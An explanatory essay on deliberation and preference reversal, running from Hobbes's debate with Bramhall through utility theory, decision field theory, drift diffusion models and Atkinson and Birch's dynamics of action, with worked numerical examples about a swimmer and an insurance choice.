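# Deliberation as alternation between competing motives, and why preferences reverse

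## What it means to deliberate between competing motives

Deliberation is the process between facing a choice and settling it, and the option a person favours can change several times along the way. For example, a woman standing beside an outdoor pool at seven in the morning thinks how well she feels after a swim and walks to the edge. A gust of wind makes her think of cold water, and she steps back. She remembers that she has paid for the whole month and steps forward again, then thinks of going to work with wet hair and retreats to the bench. Each of these considerations is a motive, meaning that taken alone it would favour one of her options. If someone asked her every half minute whether she meant to swim, her answer would keep changing. Eventually she dives in, or the pool closes before she decides.

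Such changes of mind interest decision theorists because, on a widely held view, a rational agent acts as if it were maximising a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some changes of mind fit that view easily, and others look like a fault in the agent. But people described this wavering long before anyone had a theory of utility, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave an unusually exact description of it.

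### Hobbes's account

In *The Elements of Law*, which he circulated in manuscript in 1640, Hobbes says that external objects cause conceptions, and conceptions cause the appetite or fear that determines whether a person acts. Sometimes she acts on the first appetite immediately. Otherwise, the thought of some harm that would follow makes her afraid, and she holds back. Appetite and fear may then keep alternating until she acts or some accident makes the act impossible. Hobbes uses "deliberation" to mean only this alternation.

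The will is the last appetite or fear directly before an act or omission. Hobbes compares it to a testament, which a man can change as long as he lives. The latest version becomes his will only when he dies and can no longer change it. So if the woman by the pool goes home, she had an inclination to swim but never a will to swim, because that inclination was not the last one before she acted.

*Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), describes appetite as a small motion in the body towards a thing and aversion as a small motion away from it. As a person deliberates, the good and bad consequences of an act come to mind one after another, and each raises its own appetite or aversion. Since the chain of consequences is long, hardly anyone sees to the end of it, and the person with the surest view of what will follow deliberates best.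 Hobbes finds the same alternation in other animals and concludes that they too deliberate and have wills. The university theologians whom he calls "the Schools" defined the will as a rational appetite. Hobbes objects that on their definition nobody could voluntarily act against reason, which people plainly do.

*The Elements of Law* sets two conditions on deliberation. The act must lie in the future, and there must be hope of doing it or a possibility of not doing it. *Hobbes on Hope and Deliberation*, by Bobier, points out that Aristotle held a similar view, that no one deliberates about what they do not hope for. *Leviathan* makes clear that the condition of possibility depends on the person's beliefs. Nobody deliberates about the past or about what she thinks impossible, but she may deliberate about something impossible that she believes is possible. One of Hobbes's critics gave the example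 of a man debating with himself whether to play tennis, unaware that the door of the court is shut. Hobbes agreed that the man deliberates, and added that the shut door does not yet hinder him, since he has still to form the will to play.

Oddly, on this account, earlier appetites and fears affect what a person wills only by helping to bring on later ones. If someone is inclined to swim for nine minutes and then inclined not to for the last ten seconds of deliberation, their will is not to swim. Hobbes says that a chain of consequences seems good to a person who sees more good than evil in it, which suggests adding up the two, but he never explains how the total determines which appetite comes last. The accumulation models of modern psychology differ from his account here because they keep a running total of the considerations on each side.

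### The dispute with Bramhall

The critic with the tennis court was John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, who had argued with Hobbes about free will in Paris in the 1640s. Their written exchange fills the fifth volume of *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. Bramhall thought that Hobbes had left out the reasoning. He defined deliberation as reason's inquiry into whether something is a good and fit means to an end. Unlike a string of appetites, which can only stop, an inquiry can reach an answer, and that answer can be wrong. Bramhall also objected to making the will the last item in the string, which he compared to saying that a compass needle's swinging is the same thing as its coming to rest at the pole.

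Hobbes replied that considering, understanding, reasoning, hoping and fearing all consist in imagining things, and that people give the imagining different names in different circumstances. To fear cold water is to imagine it as hurtful, so an alternation of hope and fear already contains the thoughts that Bramhall said it lacked. Hobbes also argued that the reason a man uses in deliberating is his deliberation, so Bramhall, by defining deliberation as an inquiry made by reason, had defined it as an inquiry made by deliberation. That is a good debating point, but it doesn't address the difference between reaching an answer and stopping. Hobbes partly conceded the point about the compass needle, allowing that the earlier swings are wills too, each destroying the one before, although people call them intentions and only the last makes the action voluntary.

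Hobbes had more trouble explaining how people could act against their own judgement. Bramhall cited Ovid's Medea, who says that she sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. Hobbes called the saying pretty but untrue. He argued that Medea saw many reasons to spare her children, but her last judgement was that revenge on her husband outweighed them all. That judgement led to the killing, as the last feather breaks a horse's back. Bramhall answered that judgement is "the sentence of the trier", not one of the feathers, because the understanding weighs everything else and is not itself weighed. He added that all men know from experience that they sometimes pursue what is pleasant while reason is showing them that what is honest is better. Hobbes granted that passion often prevails against wisdom, but denied that it ever prevails against the last dictate of the understanding,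 which he said a peevish fool follows as surely as a wise man does.

This reply is partly right, since much of what passes for weakness of will probably is a change of judgement at the last moment. The woman who says at lunch that she knew she ought to have swum may have thought, on the bench, that staying warm was worth more. But Hobbes counts whatever judgement the action followed as the "last judgement", so no case could count against him. Bramhall has in mind someone who judges the swim better even while she walks back to the changing room, and Hobbes can only tell her that she misdescribes her own mind.

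This is awkward for Hobbes, because elsewhere in the exchange he says that the only proof of his definitions is every man's own experience of what he means by the words. Bramhall replied there that private notions demonstrate nothing. Over Medea, the two men have switched positions on whether experience counts as evidence. Jayasekera (2025), in *Experience and Definitions in the Hobbes-Bramhall Debate on Liberty*, argues that their quarrel about experience is fundamentally about definitions. The same seems true of their dispute over Medea, which depends on what each man will allow "judgement" to mean.

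Terence Irwin complains that Hobbes has "no place" for a will that results from judging one option better than another. On this reading, a reason can only set off the next appetite. Abizadeh (2018) quotes and rejects this complaint in *Mind, Action, and Reasoning*, a chapter of *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*. He argues that for Hobbes a passion is partly a thought, so wanting the swim means both feeling moved towards it and representing it as good. Opinions cause passions, so reasoning that changes an opinion can change the will.

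This reading of Hobbes is persuasive, and it refutes the idea that his deliberators do not think, but it leaves a narrower worry unanswered. Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile* reports Tom Sorell's observation that a Hobbesian agent's deliberation does not seem to end in a conclusion. The succession of appetite and aversion "merely stops". Hobbes holds that everything has a necessary cause, including the stopping, but he does not explain why the succession stops after one appetite rather than the next.

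### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Hobbes writes about appetites, which may last a few seconds, whereas decision theorists study preferences, which are comparisons between options, and whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Suppose the woman can swim, have a coffee at the café by the gate, or go home. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two of these options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. For example, if her preferences are transitive and she prefers swimming to coffee and coffee to going home, then she prefers swimming to going home.

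When her preferences meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3 for the swim, 2 for the coffee and 1 for home represent the ranking just given as well as 100, 2 and 1 do.

The spacing matters once there is risk. Suppose the pool is crowded and the attendant tosses a coin to decide whether she gets in or has to go home. With the first set of numbers, the coin toss has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the coffee, so she is indifferent between them. With the second set, its expected utility is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so she should choose the coin toss.

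Now let her prefer swimming to coffee, coffee to home, and home to swimming. No numbers can represent this. The swim would need a higher number than the coffee, the coffee a higher number than home, and home a higher number than the swim. (Such a circle is also the starting point for money pumps, series of trades which an agent accepts one by one and which leave it worse off for certain.)

Completeness can also fail, and the failure is easy to confuse with indifference. Bramhall imagined a surgeon who gives a patient two plasters and tells him to put either one on the wound. Bramhall said that reason cannot pick between them. Hobbes answered that the patient will stop deliberating and use whichever plaster he happens to be considering, because going on would leave the wound bare. That patient is indifferent, so if one plaster were slightly softer, he would take it without further thought.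 Someone choosing between two careers may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the salary in one rises slightly. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*. A utility function cannot represent it. The function would have to give the two careers equal values because she prefers neither, and a small improvement to one would then make her prefer it.

### Three things that people call a reversal

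The woman by the pool *wavers*. At two minutes past seven she favours the swim, at four minutes past she favours going home, and in the end she chooses once. Completeness and transitivity constrain only the ranking she ends up with, so she can waver and still have a utility function. Wavering may take time, and it may suggest that her motives are closely matched.

Preferences conflict only when a person gives two settled answers that disagree. She might choose the swim over the coffee on Monday, then the coffee over the swim on Tuesday, with the same water and the same weather. Or, on a single morning, she might choose the swim if offered one or the other, yet be willing to pay more for the coffee. In each case the two answers imply opposite rankings, so no single assignment of numbers to the swim and the coffee can produce both.

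She can defend her choices as consistent by saying that she is indifferent between the options, or that Tuesday's swim was a different option because her shoulders still ached from Monday's. The second defense is often fair, but it needs a limit. If every difference in circumstances made a new option, no two choices would ever be between the same pair, and nothing an agent did could count as inconsistent.

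A *plan later overturned* is a different case. On Sunday night she resolves to swim on Monday and packs her bag, but on Monday she stays in bed. Both attitudes concern the same swim, seen from two points in time. Hobbes calls the first an intention, his word for the last appetite before sleep or other business interrupts a deliberation. On his account, the alarm clock merely restarts the deliberation, so the overturned plan is wavering interrupted by a night's sleep. This seems to overlook that packing the bag was already an action, and that a person who packs every Sunday and never swims wastes effort in a way that a person dithering on the poolside does not.

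Alternating between motives is different from learning something. Suppose the woman assigns a utility of 10 to a swim in warm water, 6 to a coffee and 0 to a swim in cold water, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the heating is on. The swim then has an expected utility of 8, so she prefers it to the coffee. When the attendant mentions that the boiler has probably failed, she lowers the likelihood of warm water to 10 per cent. The swim's expected utility falls to 1, and she heads for the café. Her choice has changed, but the utilities she assigns to the outcomes have not. This is consistent, because her opinion about the boiler has changed and, as *The Elements of Law* puts it, "our wills follow our opinions".

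On another morning, she hears nothing about the boiler but grows hungry while she stands there, so the value of the coffee, which comes with a roll, rises from 6 to 9. Her choice flips again, this time because a motive has changed while her beliefs have stayed the same. Hobbes allowed for this too, writing in *Leviathan* that the same things cannot always cause the same appetites because the body is continually changing. One way to tell the two mornings apart is to ask what she would have chosen at the start if she had known everything she knew by the end. On the morning of the failed boiler, she would have gone straight to the café, but on the hungry morning she would still have wanted to swim at first. A single function with fixed numbers for swim and coffee cannot cover all of the hungry morning, though a theorist could write one in which the value of the coffee depends on how hungry she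 is.

The wet hair fits neither description. She knew before she left the house that her hair would get wet, so she learns nothing by thinking of it, and she minds it no more today than she did yesterday. But she steps back from the edge when she thinks of it. Her beliefs and the strength of her motives can stay the same while she leans first one way and then the other, depending on which motive she has in mind. Much of the deliberation Hobbes describes, in which consequences come to mind one after another, seems to work this way.

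## How shifting attention produces wavering, delay and reversal

Hobbes did not explain how earlier considerations count towards the final choice, or why deliberation stops when it does. In *Decision Field Theory*, the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) proposed that a person keeps a running total of the considerations on each side and stops deliberating when the total in favour of one option reaches a set level. The theory began as a model of approach and avoidance, which closely resemble Hobbes's appetite and aversion. Its name refers to Kurt Lewin's "field theory" of personality, which he used to describe such conflicts in the 1930s.

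### Adding up momentary comparisons

*Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) illustrates the theory with a university that offers its staff several health insurance plans. Suppose there are only two, a cheaper plan A and a plan B that provides better care. An employee rates plan A 4 for cost and 1 for quality, and plan B 2 for cost and 5 for quality.

*Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) assumes that people attend to one attribute at a time and switch to another with a fixed probability. Plan A is ahead by 2 when the employee thinks about cost, and plan B is ahead by 4 when she thinks about quality. She adds each new comparison to a running total in which earlier comparisons gradually fade. In the table below, she keeps nine-tenths of the previous total at each step, and positive totals favour plan A.

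| Step | She thinks about | Comparison | Running total | She leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost | +2 | 2.00 | A |
| 2 | cost | +2 | 3.80 | A |
| 3 | quality | −4 | −0.58 | B |
| 4 | cost | +2 | 1.48 | A |
| 5 | quality | −4 | −2.67 | B |
| 6 | quality | −4 | −6.40 | B |

The running total is her preference state. The plan it favors changes three times, although her ratings of the plans stay the same. If she divides her attention equally in the long run, plan A averages 2.5 and plan B averages 3.5, so a utility function that gives B the higher number describes her well enough. She wavers because her attention shifts, as it does for the woman by the pool who thinks of her wet hair.

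The general rule for updating the preference state is

P(t + h) = S P(t) + V(t + h).

Here P(t) lists the strength of preference for each option at time t, and h is the length of one time step, which theorists can make as short as they like. S is a matrix, a square table of numbers, that determines how the old preferences affect the new ones. The numbers on its diagonal set how much of each option's strength survives from one step to the next (0.9 in the example). The numbers off the diagonal let options compete, so that a growing preference for one plan can suppress the preference for another. V is the *valence*, each option's momentary advantage or disadvantage on whatever the person has in mind.

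Valence in turn is a product of three matrices, V = C M W(t). M contains the ratings. W(t) contains the attention weights, which are the only part of the product that varies during deliberation. C subtracts the average weighted rating of the other options from each option's own weighted rating, so the person always judges a plan relative to the others. When outcomes are uncertain, M has more columns. Plan A might have one rating for its cost if the employee stays healthy and another if she falls ill. The average weight on the second rating then reflects both how much she cares about cost and how likely she thinks illness is.

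How deliberation ends depends on the circumstances. If the employee has an appointment to sign the contract, she takes whichever plan is ahead at that moment. If she can post the form whenever she likes before the end of the year, she decides when the preference state reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5, she would choose plan B at the sixth step, but with a threshold of 3, the same train of thought would lead her to choose plan A at the second step.

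### What makes deliberation long

To see how long a decision should take, it helps to remove the fading and the competition between options. What remains is the drift diffusion model, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares to a tug-of-war. The preference state starts at 0. It moves towards option A at an average rate m, the drift, while chance fluctuations of size s, the noise, push it back and forth. The person chooses A when the state reaches b and B when it reaches −b. When m is positive, A is the favoured option, and

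chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−2mb/s²)),

mean time to choose = (b/m) tanh(mb/s²).

Course slides from Princeton University give both formulas, with the chance of an error in place of the chance of choosing the favoured option. The function tanh is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small, and it levels off at 1 when the argument is large. A few values show how the formulas behave:

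| Threshold b | Drift m | Noise s² | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 60% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | over 99% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 69% | 15.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 52% | 1.0 |

The first two rows differ only in drift. When A is clearly better, the person chooses it almost every time and fairly quickly. When the options are nearly equal, she takes twice as long and still picks B four times in ten. Low drift therefore makes her both slower and less consistent. If she took very long but chose the same way every time, the model could fit this pattern only with a high threshold.

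Raising the threshold lengthens every decision, especially close ones. Doubling b from 2 to 4 roughly doubles the mean time when the drift is 1 and nearly quadruples it when the drift is 0.1. This is because the mean time is close to b/m for a strong drift and close to b²/s² for a very weak one. Busemeyer and Diederich suppose that people set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are in a hurry, which would explain why hurried people are more often wrong.

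More noise shortens deliberation, as the last two rows show, because large fluctuations soon carry the preference state to one threshold or the other, often the wrong one. In decision field theory, much of the noise comes from attention moving between attributes that favour different options. So, for a given threshold, someone with two strong and evenly matched motives should decide faster than someone with two weak and evenly matched ones. This is hard to square with how long people can agonise over a marriage proposal. A defender of the theory can reply that they set a high threshold because the choice is so important. That is plausible, but if theorists can raise the threshold whenever a decision turns out slow, they need some independent check on it.

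A decision procedure that wavers can still be efficient. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, shows that for a given accuracy, no procedure is faster on average than drift diffusion. It also proves that there is always a threshold that maximises the rate of correct choices. Suppose that a person faces a long run of choices, earns the same reward for each correct one and waits 2 units of time between them. With a drift of 1 and noise of 1, a threshold of 2 earns her 0.25 rewards per unit of time, and a threshold of 0.7 earns her 0.33. If the drift is only 0.1, a threshold of 2 earns her 0.10, while guessing immediately earns her 0.25. Someone who uses the same threshold for every choice therefore spends the most time on the choices where deliberation helps her least.

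A person's threshold for making a choice need not stay constant while she deliberates. *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1992) describes the threshold as the strength of an inhibition against acting. It allows that this inhibition may weaken as the disadvantages of waiting grow, but treats it as constant for short deliberations. Researchers still dispute whether the threshold falls while people deliberate.

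Busemeyer and Townsend also consider choices in which people may answer that they are indifferent. In their model, a person has a small chance of saying so each time her preference state passes through zero, so someone who hovers around zero for long enough will probably give that answer. On this account, a person who says she is indifferent may still have a slight drift towards one option, but she has changed her mind so often that she gives up.

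The same mechanism helps explain how someone might choose the swim over the coffee but put a higher price on the coffee. Busemeyer and Townsend suggest that people find a price by trial and error. A person considers a figure and deliberates between that amount of money and the thing itself. She raises the figure if she prefers the thing, lowers it if she prefers the money, and stops when she is indifferent. She can become indifferent at a figure that isn't quite right, so the price she names depends partly on the figure she began with. Choosing directly between the swim and the coffee doesn't involve this search.

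### Choosing between two evils

The drift in these formulas stays constant as the preference state changes. In Busemeyer and Townsend's fuller version, the drift is m − kx, where x is the preference state, so it depends on how far the person already leans. Leaning towards an option pushes the preference back towards the middle if k is positive and strengthens the lean if k is negative.

The theory therefore predicts that avoidance conflicts take longer to resolve than approach conflicts. Consider a patient who must choose between a painful operation and a long course of unpleasant drugs. As she comes closer to choosing the operation, she imagines the pain more vividly and shifts back towards the drugs. Then she begins to dwell on months of nausea and shifts away from the drugs too, a pattern that corresponds to a positive k. By contrast, when someone is choosing between two attractive holidays,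 each looks better the closer she comes to booking it.

With a threshold of 2, noise of 1 and exactly equal options (m = 0), the mean time to a decision is 4.0 when k = 0, about 9.0 when k = 0.5 (the patient) and about 2.3 when k = −0.5 (the holidays). The patient therefore takes about four times as long on average as the person choosing between holidays, even though both have equally matched options, because the attraction or repulsion of each option changes differently as they approach it.

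### Why a hurried choice can reverse

Time pressure lowers the threshold, and in the simple model a lower threshold makes choices less consistent. But it cannot make the person favour the other option. As long as the drift towards A is positive, the chance of choosing A stays above one half at any threshold, however low. The same holds if someone else sets the deadline. With a drift of 0.1 and noise of 1, the person chooses A 54 per cent of the time after 1 unit of time and 84 per cent of the time after 100 units. More time only strengthens the majority. (If earlier considerations fade, it does so only up to a point. With k = 0.5, the figure never rises above 58 per cent.)

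A reversal therefore requires the drift to change direction during deliberation. In 1997, Adele Diederich explained why it might, in a version of decision field theory that Busemeyer and Diederich summarise. She gave attention some persistence. At each step, the person has a certain probability of continuing to think about the same attribute, and otherwise switches. If the probability of staying is 0.9 for every tenth of a second, she spends an average of one second on an attribute before switching. She also tends to begin with the attribute that matters most to her.

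Suppose, ignoring noise, that the employee first thinks about cost, which moves her preference state from 0 towards plan A at a rate of 1 per second. After one second she turns to quality, which moves it towards plan B at a rate of 2 per second. If her threshold is 0.8, she reaches it after 0.8 seconds, while she is still thinking about cost, and chooses plan A. If her threshold is 1.5, her preference state has risen only to 1 when she turns to quality. It then falls, passing 0 at 1.5 seconds and reaching −1.5 at 2.25 seconds, so she chooses plan B. If the benefits office had set the moment of decision instead, she would have chosen plan A before 1.5 seconds and plan B after.

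With noise, the reversal becomes probabilistic, and the chance of choosing A falls from above one half to below it as the threshold rises. Busemeyer and Diederich expect this when the more important attribute weakly favours one option and the less important attribute strongly favours the other. They also find this pattern in experiments on time pressure.

Attention switching also affects how long people take to choose each option. In the simple model, the average time is the same whether the person chooses A or B. Researchers long considered this a defect, since people usually take longer to choose the less popular option. Roger Ratcliff fixed it in 1978 by letting the drift vary from one occasion to the next. In Diederich's model, the difference comes from the order in which people consider the attributes. Most people reach a threshold while they are still considering the more important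 attribute, so they choose the popular option quickly. A minority go on to the second attribute and choose the other option later. The difference in time disappears if attention never switches, or if it switches so rapidly that the two attributes are in effect averaged.

It is less clear which of the employee's two choices shows what she really prefers. If attention merely samples from fixed weights, then the drift is her preference, and a longer deliberation gives a better estimate of it. The optimality result relies on this assumption. In Diederich's model, though, a longer deliberation shifts weight from whatever came to mind first to whatever came second. Deliberating for longer seems better than ignoring quality altogether, but that hardly shows that 2.25 seconds is long enough, or that attention would settle on the right balance if she had all day.

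### Fixed scores plus noise

A *random utility model* offers a simpler explanation of why people choose differently on different occasions. It gives each option a fixed score, adds a random amount to each score when the person chooses, and predicts that she will take the option with the higher total. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised the classic version. The model is attractive because it needs no account of deliberation, but it predicts the same choice probabilities whether the person has one second or a week to decide, which is a weakness.

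If the noise is independent and of the same size for every option, a random utility model implies *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that a person who usually chooses A over B and B over C will choose A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. The difference in score between A and C is larger than the difference between A and B or between B and C, so noise is less likely to reverse it.

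Decision field theory breaks this rule when some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose that A and B are plans from the same insurer, so that any thought which makes one look good makes the other look good too. Their fluctuations mostly cancel, and a small difference between them stands out. C comes from a different insurer, and its fluctuations are unrelated to theirs. With a threshold of 2, the formula for the chance of choosing the favoured option gives:

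| Pair | Drift towards the first | Noise s² | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 69% |
| B and C | 0.2 | 4 | 55% |
| A and C | 0.4 | 4 | 60% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 69 per cent. The employee's average valuations are orderly, with A above B by 0.2 and B above C by 0.2, but she finds it harder to compare unlike things. The noise figures are also consistent. If the momentary value of each plan has a variance of 2, and the values of A and B correlate at 0.75, then the difference between A and B has a variance of 1, and the other two differences have a variance of 4. With a fixed threshold, the violation occurs whenever the variance of the difference between A and C is more than twice that of the difference between A and B.

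According to Busemeyer and Diederich, people violate strong stochastic transitivity in this way. This is weaker evidence for their theory than it may appear, because a random utility model can produce the same violation if it allows the noise in similar options to be correlated, as Thurstone's general model does. The violation refutes only the models with equal and independent noise.

A third option can also reverse the order of the first two. Busemeyer and Diederich compute an example in which a person gives 60 per cent of her attention to one attribute and 40 per cent to another. One plan scores 5 and 1 on them, and its opposite scores 1 and 5. With a low threshold, she chooses the first plan over its opposite 58 per cent of the time. They then add a near twin of the first plan, scoring 4.9 and 1.1. Her preferences for the twins rise and fall together, and the twins split the choices between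 them, getting 31 and 29 per cent, while the opposite plan leads with 40. When the threshold is two and a half times as high, so that she deliberates more, the original plan leads its opposite again, by 37 per cent to 29.

Random utility models have more trouble when adding an option makes an existing one *more* popular. With fixed scores plus noise, a new option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen, a rule known as regularity. Decision field theory can break this rule because its options compete, and similar options compete more strongly. Suppose that plans A and B are equally good and a third plan resembles A but is plainly worse. Deliberation drives the third plan's preference state far below zero, which raises A's, just as a strongly positive state would suppress it. Let A and B each receive an average push of 1 per step and the inferior plan a push of −2. If each plan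 keeps nine-tenths of its strength at each step, and the competition between the two similar plans is 0.05, then B settles at 10 and A at about 27. People have also violated regularity in experiments, which a random utility model cannot reproduce, however its noise is correlated.

### What the theory excludes

*Weak stochastic transitivity* is less strict than the strong version. It requires that a person who chooses A over B more than half of the time, and B over C more than half of the time, also chooses A over C more than half of the time. Busemeyer and Diederich acknowledge that decision field theory cannot accommodate violations of this rule, and that experimenters have occasionally reported them. The simple model cannot produce such violations because the favoured option in each pair depends on the sign of the drift, and drifts add up. If the drift is positive from B to A and from C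 to B, it must be positive from C to A.

However, this argument assumes a constant drift, and it doesn't seem to cover Diederich's version. In the noiseless example with a threshold of 1.5, cost pushed the employee towards the cheaper plan, A, at rate 1 for a second, and quality then pushed her towards the better plan, B, at rate 2, so she chose B. If a third plan, C, exceeds B in cost and quality by as much as B exceeds A, she chooses C over B for the same reason. But between A and C the difference in cost is twice as large, so cost pushes her towards A at rate 2, and she reaches the threshold after three-quarters of a second, before she considers quality. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a circle that no utility function can represent, even though her ratings on each attribute are consistent.

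One objection to this flexibility is that decision field theory has too many free parameters, numbers that researchers adjust to fit their data. The two-option model has five (the drift, the noise, the threshold, the starting point and the rate k), and each new attribute in Diederich's version adds another. Busemeyer and Diederich reply that most of these already appear in older theories. Ordinary weighted utility models need ratings and average weights, and Thurstone's general model needs the variances and correlations. Only the matrix S is new, since the starting point is usually zero. The same parameters also have to predict the choices at every length of deliberation, so researchers have many more ways to show that the theory is wrong.

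Ten years earlier, Busemeyer and Townsend had made the reply more exact by counting observations and parameters. When people choose between every pair from a set of N gambles and also put a price on each, they count N(5N − 1)/2 observations and 2N(N − 1) + 4 parameters. With two gambles there are 9 observations and 8 parameters, so the theory is barely testable. With ten there are 245 and 184, so the theory could fail the test, but about three parameters for every four observations is still a lot. The defence about time is better. If a researcher fits the theory to people's unhurried choices, lowers only the threshold and correctly predicts their hurried choices, the number of parameters does little to explain the success.

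### Which reversals fuller deliberation permits

In *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, Ertemel (2026) avoids the problem by using no numerical parameters. He considers someone who chooses once in the ordinary way and again after something has made her attend more to one of two dimensions. The options, the facts and her ranking of the options on each dimension stay the same. In his example, a household with a little money to spare can replace a car that still works or give more to charity. The car is better in this world and the gift in the hereafter, and the household is asked to reflect on both.

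Ertemel makes three assumptions. Within each way of choosing, the person follows a single strict ranking. In ordinary choice, she never chooses an option when an available alternative is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. If fuller deliberation reverses a choice between two options, the new choice must be strictly better on the emphasised dimension. So the household may switch from the car to the gift, or stay with the car, but reflection on the hereafter cannot explain a switch from the gift to the car.

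The new choice must therefore be worse on the other dimension. Otherwise it would have been the better option from the start, and she would have chosen it then. This holds for any number of options, and also when the emphasis increases in several stages. She can never return to an option she has abandoned, because each switch gives her more of the emphasised dimension and going back would give her less. With three insurance plans and a growing emphasis on quality, the employee can change her choice at most twice, each time to a more expensive plan with better care.

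Ertemel assumes the direction of the reversals. He derives the sacrifice on the other dimension and the ban on going back, and researchers could test both. His paper is entirely theoretical. It deals with choices that involve no chance, so a single slip would count as a violation.

The employee's switch from plan A to plan B when she has more time fits Ertemel's pattern, since B is better on quality and worse on cost. But extra time does not always increase the emphasis on quality. If she turns back to cost after 2.25 seconds and stays with it, she still chooses plan B with a threshold of 1.5. With a threshold of 2, she is still undecided at 2.25 seconds, and her focus on cost then leads her to choose plan A at 5.75 seconds. As her threshold rises from 0.8 to 1.5 to 2, she chooses A, then B, then A again. This is consistent with Ertemel's result, because the last stage of her deliberation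 emphasised cost. To apply that result, a researcher has to know what people think about when they have more time.

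## When the motives themselves grow and fade

On the morning when the woman by the pool was hungry, she wanted the coffee and roll more and more as her hunger grew. The decision field theory of the last section leaves out this kind of change. The employee's ratings of the insurance plans stay fixed while she deliberates, and only her attention shifts. But eating, resting and seeing friends all lose some of their appeal once a person has done them for a while, and regain it when she goes without them. If her actions change the needs that drive them, she may keep switching between two activities even though nothing around her changes.

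### The dynamics of action

The American psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch published a mathematical theory of such switching, *The Dynamics of Action*, in 1970. Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, sets out their equations and proposes a simpler version. The main idea is that wishes have inertia. A wish persists until the person satisfies it, and it grows only while something prompts it. Let T be the strength of the wish, F the strength of the prompting, and c the rate at which acting on the wish satisfies it. T then changes at the rate

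F − cT while she acts on the wish, and F while she does not.

A neglected wish therefore grows steadily. Once she acts on it, it moves towards F/c, the level at which prompting and satisfaction balance.

Suppose a man is reading near a piano. His wish to read starts at 30, with F = 2 per minute and c = 0.1, so it sinks towards 20. His wish to play starts at 0 and grows by 1 per minute. After about 21 minutes both wishes are at 21.2, and he gets up and plays. If asked earlier, he would have said he preferred reading. How long he continues an activity depends on c as well as F. In one of Revelle's simulations, an activity with half the prompting of another lasted longer once it began, because doing it satisfied the wish only a quarter as fast.

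Atkinson and Birch treat fear differently. They give each reluctance a strength N, which changes at the rate I − rN, where I is the strength of whatever prompts the reluctance and r is the rate at which resisting it wears it down. They assume that a person resists her reluctance even when she is not acting, so N levels off at I/r. Suppose the woman's wish to swim and her reluctance both start at zero, the wish grows by 2 per minute, and the cold water gives I = 3 and r = 0.1. Her reluctance is stronger at first, but it can never exceed 30, and her wish to swim overtakes it after almost nine minutes. In this theory, then, fear delays an action without preventing it. The theory also predicts that anxiety impairs people at the start of a test but not later. Its weak point is the assumption that an unsatisfied wish grows without limit, because many people who put off a swim for long enough stop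 wanting one.

Atkinson and Birch also assumed that a person always acts on the strongest tendency, which would make the man switch constantly between reading and playing. When he sits down at the piano, his two wishes are equal. If playing also has c = 0.1, his wish to play immediately begins to fall by 1.1 per minute, while his wish to read rises by 2. He should therefore return to his book at once, then to the piano, and so on, which Revelle calls "chatter". Atkinson and Birch prevented it by adding lags, so that starting an activity does not satisfy the wish straight away, much as the first bites of a pizza do little for hunger. Revelle instead gives actions inertia and lets each action inhibit the others. In his simulations, several wishes are active at once, but only one action occurs at a time. Each action lasts for a while, as the wish behind it falls and the others grow.

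The equations show that needs and actions alone can produce regular switching, but it is less certain that people's switching follows these equations. Revelle used his version to model a conversation among four people, each of whom wants to talk more the longer the others go on. Antill had reported in 1974 that as a group grows, extraverts do a larger share of the talking and introverts a smaller share. Simple changes to the group size in Revelle's model do not reproduce this pattern.

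### From need to preference and back

In 2002 Busemeyer, Townsend and Julie Stout extended decision field theory to include changing needs. The motivational value of an outcome now depends on how well it would serve a need and on how large that need is at the moment. These values replace the fixed ratings, so they determine the drift of the preference state. The preference state determines what the person does, and her action changes the need.

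A person has a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 4. If a sandwich relieves hunger as well as a glass of water relieves thirst, and the motivational value of each equals the need it serves, the drift is 2 towards the sandwich. With a threshold of 2 and noise of 4, in the simple model she chooses the sandwich 88 per cent of the time. After she eats, her hunger is 1 and her thirst is 5. The drift is now 4 towards the water, which she chooses 98 per cent of the time.

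Noise alone can also make her choose differently on two occasions, but then an observer couldn't use the time since her last meal to predict her choice. Here, though, if her hunger rises by 1 an hour and her thirst by 2, an observer can predict that, without eating or drinking, she will switch from favouring the sandwich to favouring the water after two hours, when both needs reach 8.

As on the hungry morning, fixed numbers cannot represent both choices, but a function of the option *and* the need can. It gives the sandwich 6 when her hunger is 6 and 1 when her hunger is 1, and the function never changes. At any given levels of hunger and thirst, her preferences are complete and transitive. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that plan many steps ahead. Such an agent keeps a "stock", a record of how far its internal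 state is from the ideal, and maximises the expected utility of the stock. An agent that has eaten too much will try to lose the surplus if the utility function penalises any distance from the ideal, but not if it penalises only shortage.

A theorist who claims that a changing need explains a reversal has to measure that need independently of the choice, for example by the hours since the woman's last meal. If the only evidence that she was hungry is that she took the sandwich, the same explanation could fit any series of choices.

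### Why always serving the greatest need can be ruinous

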